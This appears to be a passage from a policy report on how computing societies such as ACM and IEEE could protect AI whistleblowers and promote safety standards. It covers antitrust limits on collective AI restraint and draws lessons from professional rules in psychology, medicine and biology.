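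Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities* still showed the bill in committee in July 2026. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. In June 2026 two of its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It is unclear whether the amendment survived.

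A House discussion draft from the same month, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. But the draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, employees could gain a federal protection and lose parts of SB 53.

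Twenty-two organisations wrote to the Senate committee in June 2025 in support of S. 1792, and none of them was a computing society. Neither ACM nor IEEE-USA appears to have endorsed the bill separately. Endorsing it would be a natural step for both, since their codes require the reports that the bill protects, and charity law would allow it.

The EU's whistleblower directive sets deadlines that American law mostly lacks. The body that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive can also protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. It protects reports of illegality, but ignoring a serious hazard may be illegal because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's AI Office has an online channel for such reports. The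 engineer in San Francisco could use it, but would struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

### Speaking out and leaving

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, putting at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover risky conduct that was still legal.

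The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. ACM or IEEE could have offered to be that organisation, but neither appears to have done so.

Some employees have since resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, urged safety-minded staff to leave too in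 *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

A resignation can attract public attention and deprive a company of skills it needs. But it also removes someone who might have noticed the next hazard, and colleagues who care less about safety may take over the work. Resigning on the first day would be a poor choice for the network engineer, because the flaw would remain and they would lose access to the people who could fix it. Resigning becomes more reasonable once every internal route has failed. A society could make either choice easier by helping members find new work after they leave, which neither ACM nor IEEE appears to do for whistleblowers.

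Specialist groups have filled part of the gap. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that Karl Koch founded, directs employees of frontier developers to lawyers, many of whom work for free, and offers grants for legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, employees can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The network engineer could ask, for example, how dangerous a certain kind of connection is in a hacking test, without identifying the company or the model.

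### What a society could add

IEEE or ACM could easily afford a legal fund. If a retaliation case cost $500,000, two cases a year would take about 0.14 per cent of IEEE's 2024 revenue, or just over 1 per cent of ACM's. But legal fees are only part of what an employee stands to lose. Median pay for engineers at Anthropic is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares, according to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch. No society could replace that income for long. A fund would also duplicate grants that specialist groups already offer, so a society might do better to give those groups money.

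Court briefs are cheaper and make better use of a society's standing. If Congress passed S. 1792, many cases would depend on whether the employee reasonably believed there was a danger. A brief from ACM or IEEE could explain what a competent engineer would have concluded from the same evidence. The brief would be more persuasive if the society had already published guidance on that kind of hazard, because the employer's lawyers could otherwise argue that the society had invented its view for the case.

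Expert review is probably the most useful help a society could offer. The volunteer who assessed Castro's claim gave IEEE's Board a reason to trust it, and an official who receives a warning about a frontier model needs the same kind of help. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies receiving AI disclosures have ready access to technical experts, because an agency that cannot evaluate a report is unlikely to act on it. ACM and IEEE could keep a list of members willing to review reports at short notice, excluding anyone who works for the company concerned or one of its rivals.

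The agency, rather than the society, should receive the confidential evidence and share it with the experts under its own secrecy rules. That would keep the employee within the protected channels and spare the society from having to investigate the employer. Speed would matter more than in IEEE's old procedure. A panel that took 120 days could still help a dismissed engineer win a case, but the network engineer would need an answer within days to stop the tests.

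## Limits set by antitrust law

American courts can treat a society's rule about which models its members may build as an agreement among competitors. Such a rule affects what customers can buy, whereas supporting a dismissed engineer affects one person's job. A society usually cannot defend the rule by saying that it was meant to protect the public.

### Why a rule can count as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It applies only when separate parties act together. OpenAI may decide alone to hold a model back for a year, but if OpenAI and Anthropic agree that both will do so, they have stopped competing over release dates, and a customer or the government can sue.

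Companies can reach the same result through a society without signing an agreement with one another. In the early 1970s the Justice Department challenged a ban on price competition in the code of the American Society of Civil Engineers. According to ASCE (2007), the department argued that the society was inducing members to take part in anticompetitive agreements by requiring them to follow the code. The society settled and removed the clause. In 1975 the Supreme Court struck down a minimum fee schedule for Virginia lawyers and rejected the idea that learned professions fall entirely outside "trade".

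Unlike lawyers and consulting engineers, who often sell their own services, most ACM members are employees who do not compete with one another for customers. A court would probably look at whether executives had used the society to coordinate their companies, or whether members had jointly withheld their work. Unions are exempt from antitrust law when their members withhold work, but a society that includes managers probably is not.

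Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, such as price-fixing. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by considering whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. If the harm to competition is obvious, they may take only a "quick look" before requiring the defendants to justify the agreement.

### Four Supreme Court cases

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most important case for safety rules. The society had 69,000 members, and its code forbade them to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. If a client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The society argued that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public.

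The trial court did not examine whether this was true, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. The Court called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had chosen competition, so a private group could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The Court accepted that ethical rules that promote competition might be lawful, and suggested that the society might seek approval for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

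The usual argument for frontier AI safety norms is that competition pushes developers to release models before they have tested them properly. This argument has the same form as the engineers' defence. It may well be true, but it would not justify a private agreement to compete less. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) notes that the Court reaffirmed this principle in 2021, in a case about college athletes, and said that those who want exceptions should ask Congress.

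*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned volunteers who misused a society's name. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main rival sat on the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the society's boiler code. The executive and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then prepared the answer, which went out on the society's letterhead and suggested that such devices could be dangerous. The rival's sales staff showed the answer to customers.

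The society as a whole had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. The Court still held it liable, by six votes to three, because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. No non-profit association had previously faced treble damages (three times the plaintiff's loss) under the Sherman Act. IEEE runs a similar risk whenever an employee of one AI developer interprets a standard that a rival has to meet.

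In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the companies that misused a society's standard-setting process were liable. Nobody had sued the society, the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the association's members were due to vote on allowing plastic tubing for electrical wiring. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, and directed them at the meeting by walkie-talkie. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

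The steel companies had followed the association's voting rules. Allied Tube, the largest of them, argued that it was only trying to influence the law, since governments routinely adopted the code. The Court disagreed, because a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature. It added that private standard-setting can benefit competition if decisions rest on expert judgement and the procedures keep members with a stake in the outcome from biasing them. IEEE's cap on each interest group's share of a ballot helps prevent such bias, but it does not protect a company from antitrust liability if it recruits voters to exclude a rival.

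The Supreme Court treated professional rules more gently in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association represented about three-quarters of California's practising dentists. It required so much detail in advertisements for discounts that offering a general discount became impractical, and discouraged claims about quality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, had found the rules unlawful, and an appeals court had upheld that decision after a quick-look analysis.

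The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this analysis was too quick. Patients cannot easily judge dental care, so restricting misleading advertisements might help them compare dentists. The Court required a closer examination of the rules' effects but did not approve the rules, and the FTC eventually lost the case.

The dentists could argue that their rules helped patients choose, whereas the engineers wanted to stop clients from choosing on price. A computing society would face less antitrust risk with a rule that gives an AI developer's customers better information than with one that limits what they can buy.

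### Three imagined rules

Suppose a society considers three measures:

- **A capability ban.** No member may work on a model that can replace a team of AI researchers until the society declares that people can control such models.
- **A testing standard.** A developer that wants to claim conformity must test each model for dangerous capabilities before release.
- **A recommendation.** The society advises developers to run those tests, and nobody has to follow the advice.

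The capability ban carries the most legal risk. It directly limits what developers can produce, and its main justification is that competition leads them to build dangerous things. The society could argue that its members gain nothing from the ban, while the engineers' rule protected their fees. This difference is relevant because a pay demand was central to a 1990 ruling in which the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C. The lawyers had refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their pay. But some of the society's members might gain from the ban, particularly those with shares in a company whose best model is just below the threshold.

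The society could also argue that customers cannot see the danger in a model, just as patients cannot judge a dentist's work. This argument would support requiring a warning more than banning the building of the model.

The ban would be less legally risky because expulsion is a weak penalty. If members ignored the ban and kept their jobs, competition would hardly suffer and nobody could show much of a loss. The legal risk would grow as more people obeyed. If an effective ban cost customers $100 million, treble damages would be $300 million, more than ACM's net assets.

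The testing standard is much less risky. A developer could release a model without meeting it, and the standard would give customers useful information about the developers that did meet it. NSPE reads the 1978 ruling as directing professions to pursue safety through standards or qualifications instead of restraints on competition. But if the required tests cost $5 million per model, established developers could pay, while a start-up might not be able to. If the established developers' staff had also written the tests, the start-up could argue that they had designed them to exclude competitors. The society would need to record why each expensive requirement was necessary and accept cheaper tests that worked as well.

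The standard would carry more antitrust risk if developers promised one another to follow it, or if the largest cloud providers jointly refused to host models that did not meet it. Each company could still adopt it independently.

The recommendation carries the least risk because it binds nobody, but it is not entirely safe. The Hydrolevel letter was only an interpretation, and a society can be liable if volunteers give advice to damage a competitor. In the engineers' case, the courts also barred the society from publishing any official opinion implying that competitive bidding was unethical. MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* explains that neither free speech nor freedom of association prevented the government from limiting such agreements. But the courts' order remedied an existing illegal agreement, so a society that had never imposed a ban would have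 much more freedom to express an opinion, as long as members did not use its meetings to promise each other to comply.

### Protections a society can use

Congress gave standards bodies some protection in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If a body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project, it also faces actual rather than treble damages. The $300 million in the example above would fall to $100 million.

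The act covers bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal, and IEEE files notices under it. It does not cover the companies that take part in those procedures, or agreements on prices. It also would not cover a capability ban in ACM's code of ethics, because such a ban would not be a voluntary consensus standard.

The right to petition government offers broader protection. Competitors may jointly ask for a law even if it would reduce competition between them, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1972 that the right extends to agencies and courts. The main exception is for shams, such as a stream of baseless lawsuits meant only to obstruct a rival. ACM could therefore ask Congress to enact the capability ban with little antitrust risk, but it could not safely impose the ban itself. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI employees, is mostly protected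 because it asked the government to act.

A state can also protect a rule from antitrust law by adopting it as law and supervising how it is applied. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, because no state official had supervised its campaign against teeth-whitening businesses. A licensing board run by AI engineers would need similar supervision for the same protection.

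Finally, a society can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the department can change its mind. In 2015 the department told IEEE that it did not intend to challenge a new policy on patents in IEEE standards. In 2020, under a different administration, it wrote again to warn that the policy could discourage innovation. The department might also revise a letter about AI testing within a few years.

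### The lawsuit over slowing AI

A case now in a California federal court may test how far AI companies can go in agreeing to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on frontier developers to coordinate. He hoped they would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The common standards resemble the testing standard above, while a limit on progress is closer to the capability ban. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay the same day.

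Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). They do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and the right to petition would protect such requests anyway.

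The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same price amounts to an overcharge. They do not allege that prices rose. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs concede that no effect on the products has yet appeared. They want treble damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

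The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that an agreement exists. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", expresses an opinion and does not commit SpaceXAI to anything. The complaint's claim that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July could matter more, depending on what they discussed. By early October the defendants had received the complaint but had not answered it. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. No court appears to have ruled on the claims as of early December 2026.

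If a society had written Amodei's proposal into a binding code, the plaintiffs would have found it much easier to prove an agreement. In the engineers' case, the government could use the society's code as evidence of the agreement, and the society admitted the essential facts.

### An exemption or clearer guidance

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin work on safety, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, Gold reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The exemption does not appear to have become law.

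The best argument for an exemption is that legal uncertainty prevents useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, but that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from trying them. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points to a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models already on the market. Fear of antitrust law may partly explain that limit, but both companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

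Opponents doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration has described it as "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both more regulation and an antitrust exemption.

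Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the 1978 engineers' ruling may prevent agencies from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, even favourable guidance could not protect an agreement to slow down, and only Congress could. A third suggested that a standards organisation might address safety concerns within existing law, a role that would suit IEEE.

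The agencies could soon make that easier. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, to replace those from 2000. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted more certainty about standards and safety testing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks developers already have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). He is probably right about testing standards, but much less so about limits on how fast developers may improve their models.

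### How EU law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive "decisions by associations of undertakings", so a society's rule can violate it without separate proof that its members agreed with one another. An undertaking is roughly anyone running a business, so ordinary employees don't count. The prohibition expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

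European courts are more willing than American ones to consider a profession's public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule helped keep lawyers independent. In 2023 the court ruled that this reasoning cannot justify a rule whose object is to restrict competition, so it would probably not justify a capability ban. A testing standard would have a better chance if anyone could help write it and companies could ignore it. Treble damages are not available in the EU, but the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

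## What professional bodies in medicine, psychology and biology achieved

Psychologists, doctors and biologists have tried to restrain powerful institutions, sometimes including their own governments. Four cases suggest what a computing society might achieve against an AI developer. They concern military interrogations, executions, early genetic engineering and the first gene-edited babies.

### Psychologists and military interrogations

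After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA and the US Defense Department used harsh methods on prisoners, including sleep deprivation and, at the CIA, waterboarding. Psychologists were central to these programmes. According to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*, Justice Department lawyers declared the CIA's methods lawful partly because health professionals were monitoring them. The profession could therefore have caused the government real difficulty by refusing to take part.

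In June 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA) convened a task force, which concluded after a three-day meeting that psychologists could ethically take part in interrogations. APA's board adopted the report in an emergency session less than a week later. Critics inside and outside APA suspected that the Defense Department had shaped the policy, and in 2014 the board hired a law firm to investigate. David Hoffman, a Chicago lawyer, led the inquiry, which produced the *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015).

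Hoffman found that APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department to keep the guidelines loose, and that APA had mishandled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists (Sutton 2015, *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*). He concluded that the officials wanted to please the department and help the profession grow, and sought guidelines no stricter than the department's own, according to Courthouse News. If he is right, the employer in effect wrote the profession's rule. A task force of APA's military psychologists disputes the report's accuracy and completeness (Society for Military Psychology, *Hoffman Report*).

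Earlier, in 2008, a reform movement among APA's members had won a ban on psychologists' involvement in unlawful interrogations, which Physicians for Human Rights' *PHR Salutes APA's Ban* (2008) called a watershed. But psychologists went on working with detainees at Guantánamo Bay, and APA later closed a complaint against John Leso, who had worked there, without bringing charges, according to a letter of protest from Psychologists for Social Responsibility (2014).

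In August 2015, a month after Hoffman's report, APA's council voted 156 to 1 for a much clearer rule. Psychologists may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" any national security interrogation. The ban does not cover interrogations by domestic police, as Just Security's *What, exactly, does yesterday's American Psychological Association resolution prohibit?* points out. APA also barred psychologists from treating detainees at sites the United Nations considers unlawful, including Guantánamo.

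That December General John Kelly, whose command included Guantánamo, withdrew psychologists from work with detainees. As many as 12 had served there during the year. Kelly's spokeswoman said he would not put their credentials at risk. Many states use APA's ethics code in licensing psychologists, so those who broke the new rules could have lost the right to practise anywhere, a much greater threat than expulsion from APA alone.

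The order mostly changed who did the work. Psychiatrists, nurses and Navy medical staff took over treating detainees, and the military said it was no longer conducting interrogations at Guantánamo, only voluntary interviews. The Miami Herald also reports that Bush administration officials had originally favoured psychologists partly because the American Psychiatric Association had tougher rules. Both times, the government turned to the profession that was more willing to allow the work.

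The Pentagon also contested the ban, asking APA in January 2016 to lift it and to confirm that APA's position was "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate", according to the ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations*. The distinction matters because a state board that enforces APA's ethics code may have no grounds to punish someone for breaching a policy. APA kept the ban and later asked President Trump to withdraw psychologists from all such interrogations (American Psychological Association, 2017).

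Two years later the Defense Department's *Behavioral Science Support (BSS) for Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations* (2019) still provided for licensed psychologists to observe interrogations and advise on them, which APA forbids. The department kept the role but made it voluntary and promised not to punish anyone who declined. There appears to be no public record of a psychologist losing a licence for breaking the 2015 ban.

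### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association (AMA) has long held that doctors should not take part in executions, but the state boards that license doctors have mostly not enforced this rule. A 2009 journal article, *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions*, found that few boards, if any, had seriously investigated a complaint.

North Carolina's medical board had the only policy in the country that made breaking the AMA's rule against doctors taking part in executions punishable, according to American Medical News (2009). State law required a doctor to be present at executions, and in January 2007 the board announced that it could discipline any doctor who did more than attend, for example by monitoring the prisoner's vital signs. *Death penalty barrier lifted* (Ovaska, 2009) reports that the prison's warden then could not find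 a doctor willing to take the risk, so the state's prison department sued the board. In May 2009 the state's Supreme Court struck down the policy by four votes to three, because under the law a doctor was expected to take part in some professional capacity.

For two years, the threat to doctors' licences stopped North Carolina from finding the execution staff it wanted. Prisoners were also challenging the state's procedure in court, and that challenge kept executions on hold after the ruling, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *North Carolina Supreme Court Overrules State Medical Board's Ban on Doctor Participation* (2025).

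The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, threatened a different penalty. In February 2010 it adopted the AMA's rule and warned that it could revoke the certificate of any anesthesiologist who took part in a lethal injection (see the board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment*, 2014). Most hospitals require their anesthesiologists to be certified, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *American Board of Anesthesiologists Bars Participation in Executions*. A doctor who lost the certificate could therefore struggle to find work even with a licence.

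Two ethicists argued that a certifying organisation should not end the certification of physicians who take part in lethal injections, though they accepted that a private society such as the AMA may censure or expel them (The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011)). Their position would leave professional bodies with only the mildest penalties.

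Amnesty International USA welcomed the threat but predicted that it would have little effect on executions, because states could stop using anesthesiologists or change their procedures. In 2015 North Carolina did change its law to let other medical staff, such as nurses and paramedics, do the monitoring. Georgia law protects the licences of medical staff who take part, and many states keep the names of execution teams secret, which makes it very hard for a certifying board to find out whom to punish. The board does not appear to have revoked a certificate on these grounds.

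The United States carried out 52 executions in 2009, 46 in 2010 and 43 in each of the next two years. The later decline owed much to court challenges and to drug companies' refusal to supply the drugs. The anesthesiologists wanted to keep doctors out of executions rather than end them, but secrecy makes it impossible to count how many doctors stayed away.

Doctors' refusal to take part can halt an execution when a state has no substitute for them, as happened in California. In February 2006 a federal judge ruled that the state could execute Michael Morales with its usual drugs only if an anesthesiologist was on hand. Two agreed, then withdrew hours before the scheduled execution when they learned that they might have to intervene if Morales woke up. The state postponed the execution and has carried out none since, though further lawsuits and a governor's moratorium explain most of the delay.

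### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease or cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored the request, yet the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

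About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if their work hurt someone, and that the secretary of labor might have the final say over their rules. These warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next day they agreed to restart most experiments under safeguards and to postpone the most dangerous ones. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

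The day after the meeting ended, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 NIH replaced them with stricter and more detailed guidelines, which banned some experiments and set levels of containment for the rest. NIH sent the guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. It also planned to ask professional societies to endorse them and journal editors to have authors describe their precautions (NIH, 1976). Scientists who broke the rules now risked their funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and later lost some federal grants.

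The guidelines at first bound only research that NIH supported, but other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that most companies chose to comply even though the guidelines did not cover privately funded research. Two major bills on recombinant DNA got through committee in the late 1970s, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A third bill, in 1980, would only have required researchers not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, and it also failed. Some states and towns passed their own rules.

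Compliance also became easier over time. By 1978 NIH had found the original guidelines unnecessarily strict, and in 1981 it exempted most work with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. David Baltimore, who had joined the call for the 1974 pause, proposed with a colleague that the guidelines become voluntary and carry no penalties. NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

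None of the feared hazards had appeared by 1991, but Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, argues that it would be unfair to judge the meeting by what scientists learned later. It is fair to judge it by whether the rules changed what laboratories did, and they plainly did. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) cites this history as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The pause supports that claim, but from February 1975 the federal government was also using its funding to enforce the scientists' rules.

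### The gene-edited babies

*Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (McElheny, 2015) shows that scientists were already discussing limits on gene editing in 2015, with Asilomar as a model. That December, the organisers of an international summit, whose hosts included the American and Chinese science academies, declared it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. China's health ministry had prohibited the practice in 2003, but its guidelines for fertility clinics set no clear criminal penalty.

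In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, hoping to produce children immune to the virus. Two of the women became pregnant and had three babies in all. A few American scientists had known of the plan and objected privately, but none had alerted the public.

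The university dismissed He in January 2019. That December a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, while two colleagues received shorter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, since none of the three was a qualified doctor, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Prosecutors also accused them of violating ethical principles, but the summit's declaration had no legal force. China later made implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime in itself.

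Unlike in the other cases, the profession was trying to restrain one determined researcher, not a powerful institution that wanted the work done. This was an easier task, but the guidelines still failed. The prison sentence came too late to prevent the births, though it may deter others.

### What the successes had in common

The table applies the report's five conditions for a binding rule to the four cases.

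| | Interrogations (2015 ban) | Executions | Recombinant DNA | Gene-edited babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite content | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially from 1976 | Partly, since "broad agreement" is vague |
| Reach over those who decide | No, commanders decide | No, states decide | Yes, scientists chose their experiments | Yes in principle |
| Detection | Easy at a known base, hard at secret sites | Hard, since states hide names | Fairly easy, through local committees and publications | Failed until after the births |
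| Costly sanction | Loss of state licence | Loss of licence or certification | Loss of federal funding | None from the profession, then prison |
| Legal footing | State licensing laws, with some doubt | Courts rejected the licence threat | Terms of federal grants | Criminal law |
| Outcome | Psychologists left detainee work at one base | States used other staff or secrecy | Laboratories changed their practice | Three births |

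The control of recombinant DNA research was the clearest success, and the withdrawal of psychologists from Guantánamo was a partial one. In both cases, the profession wrote a definite rule, and violators would have been fairly easy to identify. A government body could also impose a penalty that mattered to them, so neither profession had to rely on expelling people from a society.

The recombinant DNA rules changed the experiments because the scientists who accepted the rules were the people who would have done the work. The success in psychology was much smaller because psychologists did not decide whether to hold or question prisoners, and their employer could assign much of their work to someone else. A rule for staff can stop an activity only if the employer needs that kind of staff and cannot replace them, as California found in 2006.

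The 1974 pause is the main exception, since it worked without any formal penalty, but it had unusual advantages. Few laboratories could yet do the experiments, the scientists who proposed the pause were giving up work of their own, and everyone expected a meeting to reconsider it within months. It also covered only certain experiments, so laboratories that complied could continue their other work. A short pause on one kind of AI training might have similar advantages if the leading researchers at every frontier developer supported it, but an indefinite pause would not.

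### Are these cases representative?

These four cases are famous and not a random sample, so they cannot show how often professional rules succeed. They could understate success, because scandals attract historians while a doctor's quiet refusal to work at an execution usually goes unrecorded. They could also overstate it, since Asilomar is famous partly because scientists were proud of it, and less successful attempts at restraint may have been forgotten.

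Comparisons within each case are more informative because they hold the profession and often the employer constant. North Carolina's doctors had been under the AMA's rule for years, but the warden struggled to find one once the medical board threatened their licences. At Guantánamo, psychologists stayed after the 2008 ban but left after the 2015 one. These comparisons suggest that an outside penalty matters, although other things changed too. By 2015, Hoffman's report had embarrassed APA, and the government had less need for psychologists at Guantánamo.

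None of the four cases shows a professional society restraining a powerful employer for years without help from a licensing board, funder or court. A wider search might find one that does, and it would count strongly against this view.

### How AI companies differ

A second objection is that AI developers differ from hospitals and public funders. Hospitals require anesthesiologists to be certified, but no AI developer requires its engineers to have a certificate from ACM. NIH could attach conditions to research because it funded the work, whereas investors and customers pay for most frontier AI. This is a strong objection to copying the Asilomar arrangement directly.

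The closest parallel is the companies that voluntarily followed NIH's guidelines. Their example is mildly encouraging, but they had reasons to comply that AI developers may lack. The guidelines were becoming less strict, Congress was considering tougher rules, and containment seldom meant giving up a product that was ready to sell, as withholding a finished AI model does.

In another respect, AI companies should be easier to restrain than the opponents in the first two cases. When professional rules obstructed North Carolina, the state could sue its own medical board and later rewrite the law. The Pentagon could keep employing psychologists under its own instructions. A company can lobby, sue or move some of its work abroad, but it cannot change the law by itself. If a legislature backed a society's rule with a penalty, a developer would have fewer ways to avoid it than North Carolina or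 the Pentagon had.

However, AI developers may find it easier to replace staff who refuse. The military needed psychiatrists and nurses to replace psychologists, and states needed someone with medical training to monitor a prisoner. An AI company can give an engineer's work to a colleague or, increasingly, to an AI system, which no professional body can discipline.

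## Competing explanations for the weak influence on AI companies

The most effective professional rules in medicine and biology had the backing of a government body. Computing societies mostly lack that backing, but they have also made little use of powers that don't need it, such as recommending that developers publish their test results. Each of the five main explanations for this implies something an outsider could check.

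### Few AI company staff belong

If staff at frontier developers ignored the societies, few would be members or sit on committees. No society appears to publish the figures needed to check this. ACM's *SIG Membership Statistics* counts members by subject group, and neither IEEE nor AAAI seems to offer a count by employer.

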